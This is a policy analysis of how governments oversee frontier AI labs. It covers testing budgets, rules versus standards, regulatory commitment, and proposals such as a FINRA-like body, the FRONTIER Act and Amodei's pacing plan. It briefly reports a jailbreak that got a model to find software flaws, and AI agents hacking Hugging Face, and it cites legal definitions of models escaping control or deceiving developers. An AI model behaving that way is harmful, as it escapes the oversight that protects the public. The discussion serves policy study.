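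Governments also lack an agreed measure of severity. Washington had published no scale for judging whether Amazon's jailbreak, GPT-5.6's hacking skill or the false tip to Philadelphia police was serious enough for officials to step in. The EU and the states start from computing power, and the Chinese standard starts from the share of bad answers, but neither figure measures how much harm a model could do. A better measure would need people who can test frontier models, and governments employ few of them.

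### Who can test a frontier model

CAISI, the US testing body, had about $15 million in fiscal 2026, by IFP's count: $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. IFP estimated that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do everything President Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan assigned to it.

IFP wants the center to grow, and its $84 million figure covers work, such as shaping international standards, that matters little to a lab waiting for a review. Its $26 million figure for a minimal center that runs basic tests and writes baseline standards may be more telling. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, so it seems to accept roughly that minimum, though it prepared the request before Mythos came out. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people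 if the center spent nothing on computing.

Turnover has made this worse. The government hired one director of the center in April and fired him within days (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026), and the head of the center's parent institute has filled in since. By November the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope this will bring the center more prominence and money. But if the testers answered to the White House, a favorable test result would be less useful to a lab in a dispute with it.

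Britain spends much more than the United States. Its AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget.

The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. Either way the team is small for its job, even with the 38 people the office began adding that week. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

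Money explains only part of the difference between the British institute and the EU AI Office. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, took months to hire anyone, and could employ only EU citizens. The British institute could pay above normal civil service rates and recruit from nearly every country. At least two people had left the AI Office for the British institute that year.

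Unlike the British institute, which has many testers but no power over labs, the AI Office has power over them but few testers. It used that power quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it was first allowed to, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But requesting information takes fewer experts than checking whether it is true. In the United States, the NSA has the expertise, but outsiders cannot check its work.

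### When a published rule is worth its cost

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) is the best-known economic analysis of whether to write rules in advance or decide each case as it comes. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while officials or judges give a standard its content afterwards. (China's technical standard contains many rules in this sense, such as its 90 percent pass mark.) A rule takes more work to write because someone has to work out the right answer beforehand, but a standard takes more work to apply because someone has to do this in each case. With so few frontier labs, it might seem sensible to decide each case as it comes.

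Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 to apply, while a standard costs 10 to write and 10 to apply. After *n* uses, the rule has cost 100 + *n* and the standard 10 + 10*n*. Both total 110 after ten uses, and the rule is cheaper from then on. After 50 uses, the rule has cost 150 and the standard 510. Each time a lab's lawyer has to work out what the law requires counts as a use, even if no official gets involved.

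This may help explain why China wrote such detailed tests. At China's recent pace of about two accepted filings a day, a rule with these costs would pay for itself in less than a week. American officials dealt with only a handful of labs, so they could more easily convince themselves that a phone call was enough.

Fast technical change weakens the case for rules, because a rule can go out of date before it has paid for itself. Suppose the government must rewrite the rule, at the full cost of 100, after every *L* uses, while the standard's general wording survives. Ignoring the standard's one-time cost of 10, the rule is cheaper in the long run only if

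100/*L* + 1 < 10,

which means that each version must last at least 12 uses. If six labs each released four models a year, and each release counted as one use, a version would have to last six months. A test for a particular hacking technique might not last that long. A duty to send the government a safety report before release could last for years.

If each revision of a rule cost only 30, a version would need to last just four uses, or two months in the same example. This is a reason to write rules with a number or a list that an agency can update without rewriting the whole text. California's yearly review of its definitions works a little like this, though the legislature still has to act. Kaplow also distinguished a law's timing from its complexity. A rule can be long and detailed, like China's list of 31 risks, or very simple, like the EU's computing threshold. Simple rules tend to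 be quicker to revise, but they catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

Fast change also makes standards harder to apply. They normally get easier with use, because each published decision helps people predict the next one. That benefit shrinks if models change so quickly that last year's decisions are little help in predicting this year's. It disappears if officials settle every case privately, because the tenth lab then has as much to work out as the first. On these grounds the June order was worse than either of Kaplow's options, since Anthropic had neither a rule nor a published standard to apply to its models beforehand.

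### Why investors want a regulator with limited discretion

The damage from unpredictable decisions begins before any official makes one. Economists worked this out in the 1980s and 1990s, when governments were selling state telephone companies and wanted private owners to invest in them. For example, a regulator might promise to allow a company $200 million a year in revenue if it spends $1 billion laying cables that cost $50 million a year to run. At that rate, the company would recover its investment in about seven years. But once the cables are in the ground, the regulator comes under pressure to lower phone bills and cuts the company's revenue to $60 million. The company keeps operating, because earning $10 million a year above running costs is better than earning nothing. It would then need a century to recover its investment, so an investor who expects the cut will not lay the cables.

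*Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector* (Spiller and Vogelsang, 1994) calls this administrative expropriation. The remedy is credible commitment, meaning arrangements that make it hard for a government to break its promises. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) compared Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom, and found that many kinds of regulation could work as long as something restrained arbitrary official action. Without credible commitment, it found, long-term investment did not happen.

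Britain was a puzzle, because the party in power usually controls both the government and Parliament, and could rewrite almost any promise. Yet investment in telephones jumped after the government sold British Telecom. Spiller and Vogelsang attribute this partly to a run of Conservative election victories, and partly to several restraints that were weak individually but reinforced one another:

- the company's license set out how officials would regulate prices, and British courts have a strong tradition of upholding contracts;
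- officials needed the agreement of more than one agency to change the license against the company's will;
- governments usually published a report before a major change, which gave companies time to object;
- career officials ran the departments, and the regulator's head usually served longer than the minister who appointed him.

A frontier lab resembles a telephone company in some ways. *Transaction Cost Regulation* defines a utility by wide consumption, large economies of scale, and investments that have little value in any other use. Labs have the first two and partly meet the third, since the money spent on a training run can't be recovered but data centers and chips can serve other customers. Models also age quickly, which makes even a short interruption costly. If a model sells well for six months, an 18-day shutdown like the one in June takes away a tenth of its commercial life.

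Few of the British restraints existed in the American federal cases. The Pentagon had a contract with Anthropic, but the damage from the designation fell outside it. In June the need for several agencies to agree did not restrain Lutnick, who could impose the controls without any interagency review, but Anthropic had to satisfy specialists from several agencies before he lifted them. Officials published nothing in advance. The voluntary review and the incident reporting demand depend on executive decisions that a president can change alone. Washington also has less continuity among officials. Spiller and Vogelsang cite figures from 1983 showing one political appointee for every five senior career officials in the United States, against one for every 40 in Britain.

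The EU comes closest to the British arrangement. Changing the AI Act takes a public proposal and the agreement of both the Parliament and the Council, and the Commission can turn a lab's commitments into a formal decision that courts will review. American states also publish draft laws and have courts that can review them, but New York's deal shows how much a governor can change, and Congress can override state laws entirely. China publishes drafts and gives labs time to prepare, but it has no courts that could make the Party keep its commitments, as Manus found when officials ordered its sale reversed.

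However, Levy and Spiller found that commitment may require inflexible rules. Jamaica, for example, got a much more dynamic telephone system under a rigid arrangement that gave officials little discretion. Spiller and Sampson, in *Regulation, institutions and commitment*, defended the arrangement as a "second-best" answer to the country's institutions, though critics thought it protected a monopoly. Inflexible rules suit AI models less well than telephone cables, because a regulator tied to its current tests could miss new dangers.

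The solution may be to set a fixed procedure and leave the technical content of the rules open. *The Institutions of Regulation* separates the limits on a regulator's discretion from its rules on prices and market entry, and argues that those rules matter mainly once the limits are in place. A lab can plan around a 30-day review more easily than around one that might take 10 days or 90.

There is no evidence yet that these disputes have led labs to invest less. Investors may expect AI to be so profitable that they accept the risk, or they may expect any restriction to be brief because the administration wants to beat China. I think the uncertainty is more likely to affect what labs do than how much they spend. For example, it may make them slower to release models that are good at finding software flaws, including to the people who would fix those flaws.

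### What each side bargains with

A lab can offer officials early access to its models, computing power for tests, its engineers' time and candid reports of what went wrong. Officials can offer, or threaten to withhold, a launch date, a contract or a place for the lab's customers on an approved list. Delay usually hurts the lab more, because it loses revenue every day that a finished model goes unused, while officials lose little by waiting another week. The lab has more leverage when the government needs its product. For example, the Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude, and the NSA reportedly started using Mythos during the ban.

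In June, Anthropic complied with an order that it thought was wrong and that lawyers called legally shaky. The slowness of courts does not fully explain this, because Judge Lin blocked the Pentagon's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, and the June controls lasted 18 days. But in June Anthropic could not have known how long the controls would last or how long a lawsuit would take, and export control law gave it fewer grounds to sue.

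Winning in court might also have achieved little. Spiller and Vogelsang point out that a British government that lost a case could often get the same result through a slightly different procedure. Similarly, if a judge had struck down Lutnick's letter for covering access to a model, Lutnick could have issued a narrower one covering the weights or found another legal basis. Anthropic would then have used up its goodwill for a brief victory.

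Anthropic had more reason to protect that goodwill in June than in March. When it sued the Pentagon, the talks had collapsed and the ban threatened several billion dollars of its revenue, so suing risked little more. In June, the Commerce Department could restore the whole product within days and would also have a say over the next model. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that industry representatives told Politico they were afraid even to press the White House for clarity. One adviser to the labs said it felt like "walking on eggshells." These anonymous remarks may be exaggerated, but they are consistent with Anthropic's silence about its own customer's lawsuit.

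Labs may also have complied because they partly agreed with officials. A company that shares the government's concerns but dislikes its methods has some reason to talk before suing. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases. Dean Ball, who had written the administration's AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, called officials' concerns "100 percent legitimate" but thought the officials were probably overreacting.

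### Who loses from a private settlement

A private settlement can suit both sides. The lab can offer its product again, while officials get better access to its models and avoid a ruling that might limit their power. Privacy also lets engineers discuss an unpatched flaw without revealing it to attackers.

Rivals have to start again without knowing what satisfied officials last time. They may also be held to terms that suit only a large company. Anthropic can supply computing power for government tests and OpenAI can keep engineers in Washington, but a lab with 50 employees might struggle to do either. If officials come to expect such concessions, the terms of the first settlement become an informal entry requirement for other labs.

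Customers and the public cannot tell what they gained or lost from the changes. Fable 5's users cannot weigh the extra blocked requests against the safety gained, and outside researchers cannot check whether OpenAI's unlisted changes made GPT-5.6 safer.

The large labs have mixed interests. By late June, executives who had welcomed Trump's promise to leave AI alone were telling Politico that his case-by-case approach did more damage than anything Biden had proposed. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, said the industry was preparing a coordinated push for "an actual framework." Published rules would protect each large lab from being the next to receive a letter. But they would also let smaller competitors read the terms, which would reduce the advantage a large lab gets from good contacts in Washington.

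## Proposals for a standing AI regulator and the industries they copy

Three proposals from the second half of 2026 would replace this private bargaining with a permanent institution. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants an industry-funded body that tests models before release. A bipartisan group in the House of Representatives wants a new office in the Commerce Department and emergency powers with deadlines. Dario Amodei wants an agency that could stop a lab from training a model.

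The table draws on Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Some details of Amodei's plan come from Parekh's summary in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026).

| | Hassabis's standards body | FRONTIER Act | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
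| Who decides | A private body under federal oversight | The commerce secretary, after consulting a new under secretary for AI security | A government agency, using its own testers or ones it licenses |
| What triggers review | Scores above a threshold on the body's benchmarks | More than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, with heavier duties for larger companies | The start of training or internal use |
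| Deadlines | Up to 30 days of review before release | Emergency orders lapse after 45 or 90 days | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next |
| Grounds for blocking | Failing the body's tests, once they are mandatory | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Dangerous capabilities without safeguards to match |
| Appeal | None named | A hearing at the department, then federal court | A defined administrative process |
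| Funding | Mostly industry | Fees cover registration; Congress would have to fund the rest | Left to legislation |
| Status in early December 2026 | Proposal | Pending in the House | Outline; Anthropic has adopted some steps |

### A body modeled on the stockbrokers' regulator

Hassabis published his essay on July 14, two weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models. He proposed that labs start by volunteering their models for review. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The requirement would cover American and Chinese models, whether open or closed. The proposed body would revise its tests about every quarter. It would write them with the labs at first, then add tests the labs had never seen so that labs could not train their models to pass them.

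The model for this body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA writes and enforces rules, watches the market for manipulation and insider trading, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes. It is a private nonprofit funded by members' fees.

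Federal law requires nearly every brokerage firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA, with more than 3,000 member firms, is the only one. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules. After FINRA files a proposed rule, the SEC publishes it for comment. The SEC then normally has 45 days to approve the rule, reject it or open a longer proceeding, which can extend the total to 240 days.

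A disciplinary case can go through five stages:

1. FINRA's enforcement staff investigate. They can demand records and testimony from any member.
2. If they file a complaint, a hearing officer and usually two people from the industry decide the case.
3. The losing side can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA committee with members from inside and outside the industry.
4. The firm or broker can then appeal to the SEC, which looks at the case afresh.
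5. A federal appeals court can review the SEC's decision.

FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and expulsion usually ends its business. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body cannot use that much government power unless the government reviews its decision first. A private AI standards body that could keep a model off the market would face the same argument. To guard against it, Congress would have to let a federal agency review each decision to block a model before it took effect.

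Some critics think FINRA is too lenient with brokers because they fund it. They point out that Bernard Madoff ran an enormous fraud from a firm that FINRA and its predecessor examined regularly, though the SEC missed it too. Other critics think FINRA is effectively a government agency. Hester Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, argued in a 2015 paper that it was no longer really self-regulation and was not properly accountable to either the industry or the public.

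Much of this would be hard to copy for AI, starting with the SEC. Congress created the SEC in 1934 and four years later provided for private associations under its supervision. The SEC can review FINRA's rules and penalties, but no equivalent agency exists for AI that could review those of Hassabis's proposed body.

The small number of labs is also a problem. FINRA can fill a hearing panel with people whose firms barely compete with the accused, but with perhaps six frontier labs, an industry panelist would often work for a direct rival that gains customers each day the accused is delayed. FINRA could also lose almost any single member with little effect on its budget, while an AI body funded equally by six labs would lose a sixth of its income if one refused to pay.

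Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the situation became serious enough. Competitors who agree to hold back their products normally risk an antitrust suit. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court let the exchange fix its members' commissions because the SEC had statutory power to supervise those rates. A voluntary AI body without statutory backing could not count on the same protection.

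The proposal was nonetheless popular in the industry. Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised it (Peers, *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*), and a week later Kahn reported that support was growing (*A FINRA for AI?*, 2026). Hassabis said he wanted the body running before the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Three days after his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). In early December it was only a plan, though the Super Intelligence Force could still let the industry set up such a body.

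### Emergency orders that expire

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with two more members from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Under the bill, the commerce secretary would appoint an under secretary for AI security, who would write the detailed rules through notice and comment. The duties come in three tiers, which the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

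- Any company that has trained a model above the computing threshold must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- A large developer must also register, publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. This tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.
- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, must also hire a verifier that the government has licensed.

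The verifiers would do more than the auditors in Illinois, who check only compliance. A verifier would judge whether the lab's safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would report at least every six months. The lab would have 14 days to describe its fixes, and the verifier another seven to say whether they were adequate. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours.

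Labs would not need permission to release a model, but the secretary could suspend or restrict one that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

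An emergency order would work like this:

1. The secretary notifies the lab and gives it a chance to answer and to fix the problem. If the danger is too close for that, he explains why in writing.
2. He issues a provisional order, effective when the lab receives it. It must state the preliminary reasons and the conditions for lifting it. Congress gets a copy within three days.
3. The lab has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. He must show the lab all the information he relied on, and he bears the burden of proof.
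4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or sooner if the hearing ends early. To continue the restrictions, the secretary needs a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and he can renew it only on new findings.
5. The lab can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, then in the D.C. Circuit.

This proposal would fix many of the defects of the June export order, but it has its own weaknesses. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional claims. The hearing officer would answer to the secretary who issued the order. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary, who has the expertise, but could overrule the under secretary's advice. The secretary could also renew a final order any number of times.

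The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A lab could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. This protection is strong, but it depends on the reason officials give. If they cited ordinary concerns about foreign spies or an unreliable supplier, they could argue that the clause did not apply. They would then have more freedom to act than if they had claimed a catastrophic risk.

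The House referred the bill to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, one of the sponsors wanted to add language on containing models and hoped for a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The House had been slow with AI bills generally. Eleven cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

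### Stopping a model before it is trained

Amodei was already impatient with Congress in June, when his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. By July, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), he wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could, from its first day, block a release.

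His November plan goes further by also covering models that a lab uses only internally. It has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the labs, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a way to pace frontier development as a whole. The evaluators would have the same access as employees. Parekh, who spent two decades at Goldman Sachs, compares them to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks.

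To control the pace of frontier AI development, Amodei had considered limiting the computing power that labs use to make models more capable. He now prefers that an agency block any model that passes a capability threshold without matching safety and security, because this rewards labs for improving their safeguards. Parekh thinks the testing and pacing rules together come close to requiring a license to train, since the agency could stop a training run even if no disaster was imminent.

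Amodei asks for a defined administrative process so that officials cannot decide arbitrarily or in secret. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they have followed every rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees about liability but considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay the same day that also called for limits on how capable AI becomes, but it gave the government no role in enforcing them. Anthropic has meanwhile started a 14-day version of the speed limit on its own.

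### What going first costs a medical device maker

Medical devices offer some evidence on what happens when a company brings regulators something new. In the United States, makers of high-risk devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves, need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling them. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Dora Stern used decades of these approvals to compare the first device of each type with later ones. She identified the types by the FDA's product codes, which group similar devices.

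The first entrants spent 34 percent longer in review than the followers, a difference of 7.2 months, which implies roughly 28 months for a first entrant and 21 for a follower. Stern estimated that a delay of this length amounts to at least 7 percent of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Small companies were less likely to go first, as one would expect if the delay is harder for them to afford.

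Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was. They fell meaningfully once the FDA published objective guidelines on the evidence it wanted for a type of device. Much of the delay therefore seems to have come from reviewers and companies working out how to judge the product, rather than from the difficulty of understanding new technology.

The quicker release of GPT-6 Astra, after the delays of June, looks a little like this, though one comparison proves little.

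Stern's result also has limits as evidence about AI. The FDA chooses when to write guidelines and may do so once its reviewers understand a device better, so reviews might have sped up somewhat anyway. She measured only the speed of reviews, not whether faster ones let more dangerous products through. A second heart valve also resembles the first more closely than next year's AI model will resemble this year's, so a guideline for AI may help fewer later entrants before it goes out of date. But a seven-month delay would matter much more to an AI lab than to a device maker, because it could exceed a model's commercial life.

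The FDA also has a formal process for negotiating with a company before it applies. In a *pre-submission*, the company sends written questions, such as whether a planned clinical trial would be large enough. FDA staff normally reply in writing within about 70 days and can meet the company a few days later. The company drafts the minutes and the FDA can correct them. The service is free, and the FDA says it intends to stand by its advice unless new information warrants a change.

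The law lets a company and the FDA agree in writing on the plan for some medical device trials. The FDA may then depart from that plan without the company's consent only if it identifies a substantial scientific issue essential to judging the device's safety or effectiveness. Lutnick's June settlement with Anthropic bound the government much less, because he could reimpose the controls whenever circumstances changed.

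A similar pre-submission channel for AI would let a lab ask the regulator, before training finished, which hacking tests its model would have to pass. Waiting seventy days for an answer would be too slow for many releases, but a lab could ask early. Pre-submission minutes usually stay confidential, so AI would also need published guidelines that other labs could learn from.

### Capture and the cost of permission

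David Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, and he used the same term for Amodei's November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture, argues that industries usually obtain the regulation they want, because a few companies with a lot at stake organize more easily than millions of customers who each lose a little. Often companies most want to keep newcomers out. From 1938 until Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, for example, federal regulators admitted no new major carriers.

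People who want more regulation share some of this worry. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that people accuse the company of capture, and says it has tried to put caution ahead of speed.

Motives are hard to check, so it is more useful to ask who would gain from each rule. Suppose the speed limit makes every lab wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next, and a rival is 60 days behind the leader. The leader resumes on day 90 and the rival on day 150, so the gap is still 60 days. Without the wait, the leader could use its better model to pull further ahead, so it probably loses something under this rule.

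Testing is more vulnerable to capture. A fixed cost of $20 million a year would ruin a start-up but barely affect a lab with billions in revenue. A lab that helps write the tests can also choose ones that suit its own models. Hassabis's proposed body is the most exposed, because the labs would pay for it and help write its first tests. Independent board members and hidden tests would reduce the danger, but the body would still need staff who understand frontier models, and most of those people work at the labs.

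Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, objects to licensing itself. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argued that people should generally be free to try new technologies, and that the law should deal with harms as they appear. On this view, officials who must approve a product in advance will delay it over dangers that may never materialize, and nobody will count the benefits lost in the meantime. Stern's findings give him some support, since the pioneers were hurt by uncertainty that had little to do with their technology.

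His argument is weaker where a harm is very large or hard to reverse. A court can award damages after a faulty product injures someone, but it cannot recall the weights of an open model. In 2026, OpenAI waited for officials to approve GPT-5.6 even though there was no licensing law, so the alternative to a license was not much like permissionless innovation.

The three plans differ in how much they deserve Thierer's criticism. Hassabis's tests would become a license once they were mandatory, and Amodei's agency could withhold permission even earlier. The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to operate a frontier model, but it gives officials no stated grounds for refusing the filing. This is closer to registering a company than to getting a drug approved.

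Small developers also object to the bill. Its sponsors answer that duties depend on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. That is mostly true of the expensive duties, but the lowest tier has no revenue threshold, and a company there could owe up to $1 million a day for failing to publish a report or disclose an incident. The bill also counts the original training run when a developer modifies an existing model, so a start-up that adapts a huge open model might become a frontier developer without having done much training itself. Congress could fix this by counting only the computing power that the start-up used.

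Open models are hard to regulate partly for technical reasons. Hassabis would test the most capable ones before release and put open-source representatives on the board, which is fairer than the White House framework that leaves them out. He also expects labs to help fix serious flaws found after release, but the developer of an open model cannot update copies that others have downloaded. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders cover modified versions of a restricted model, but they bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. An unrelated user could probably keep running a copy.

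Some officials will worry that any formal process is too slow for an emergency. The FRONTIER Act addresses this fairly well, because a provisional order can take effect within hours. Hassabis's essay proposes no emergency power, so officials facing a sudden danger would probably go back to export controls.

### The June jailbreak under each plan

The dispute over Fable 5, which began when Amazon reported a narrow jailbreak, is a good test because the facts are fairly well known.

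The FRONTIER Act might not have required anyone to report the jailbreak. It defines a *critical safety incident* as stolen or altered weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, or a model that deceives its developer. Researchers who trick a model into finding software flaws have caused none of these. The public could report incidents to the under secretary, but only those of the same kind. Anthropic's verifier would be the natural recipient of a report about the jailbreak. If the discovery undermined the verifier's earlier approval of Fable's safeguards, the verifier would have to tell the under secretary and Anthropic within seven days.

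Under the formal process, the commerce secretary could still have acted on June 12, but he would have had to send Anthropic his reasons and the conditions for lifting the order. He could also have restricted only certain users or functions. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on Monday, June 15, he would have had until July 15 to decide, and the order could have lasted until July 22. He would have had to answer a separate request to lift the order by June 29. The actual controls ended on June 30, after 18 days, so the formal process might have been no faster, and a court could not have reviewed the order in that time.

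However, Anthropic would have had much more to argue with. It could have said that a few software flaws fell far short of $1 billion in damage, and that help available from weaker models was already public. The second argument would be harder to make because the bill excludes publicly accessible information from its definition of catastrophic risk only if people can get it from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic's comparison with Kimi K2.7 would not meet that exclusion, so the company would have to rely on the separate requirement that a model's help with a weapon not be publicly available.

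If Hassabis's proposed body had existed, Amazon would have known where to send its finding. The body would probably have tested Fable before its release and would have had access to other labs' models, so it could have repeated Amazon's experiment on them within a day or so. During the voluntary stage, it could only have advised Anthropic to fix the flaw. Under the plan, the Commerce Department could still have sent its letter, though officials would have found it harder to ignore a technical report that called the jailbreak minor. Anthropic could have disputed the body's test results, but Hassabis doesn't say who would hear an appeal.

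Under Amodei's plan, evaluators already working inside Anthropic could have examined the jailbreak on the evening the company learned of it. The agency would then have asked whether Fable's safeguards matched its capabilities. The government's best argument in June was about the power of the underlying model, so it would have been relevant to that question. Anthropic could have pointed to its safety margin, but its comparison with weaker models would have counted for less. The company might well have had a harder case to make under its chief executive's plan than under the FRONTIER Act.
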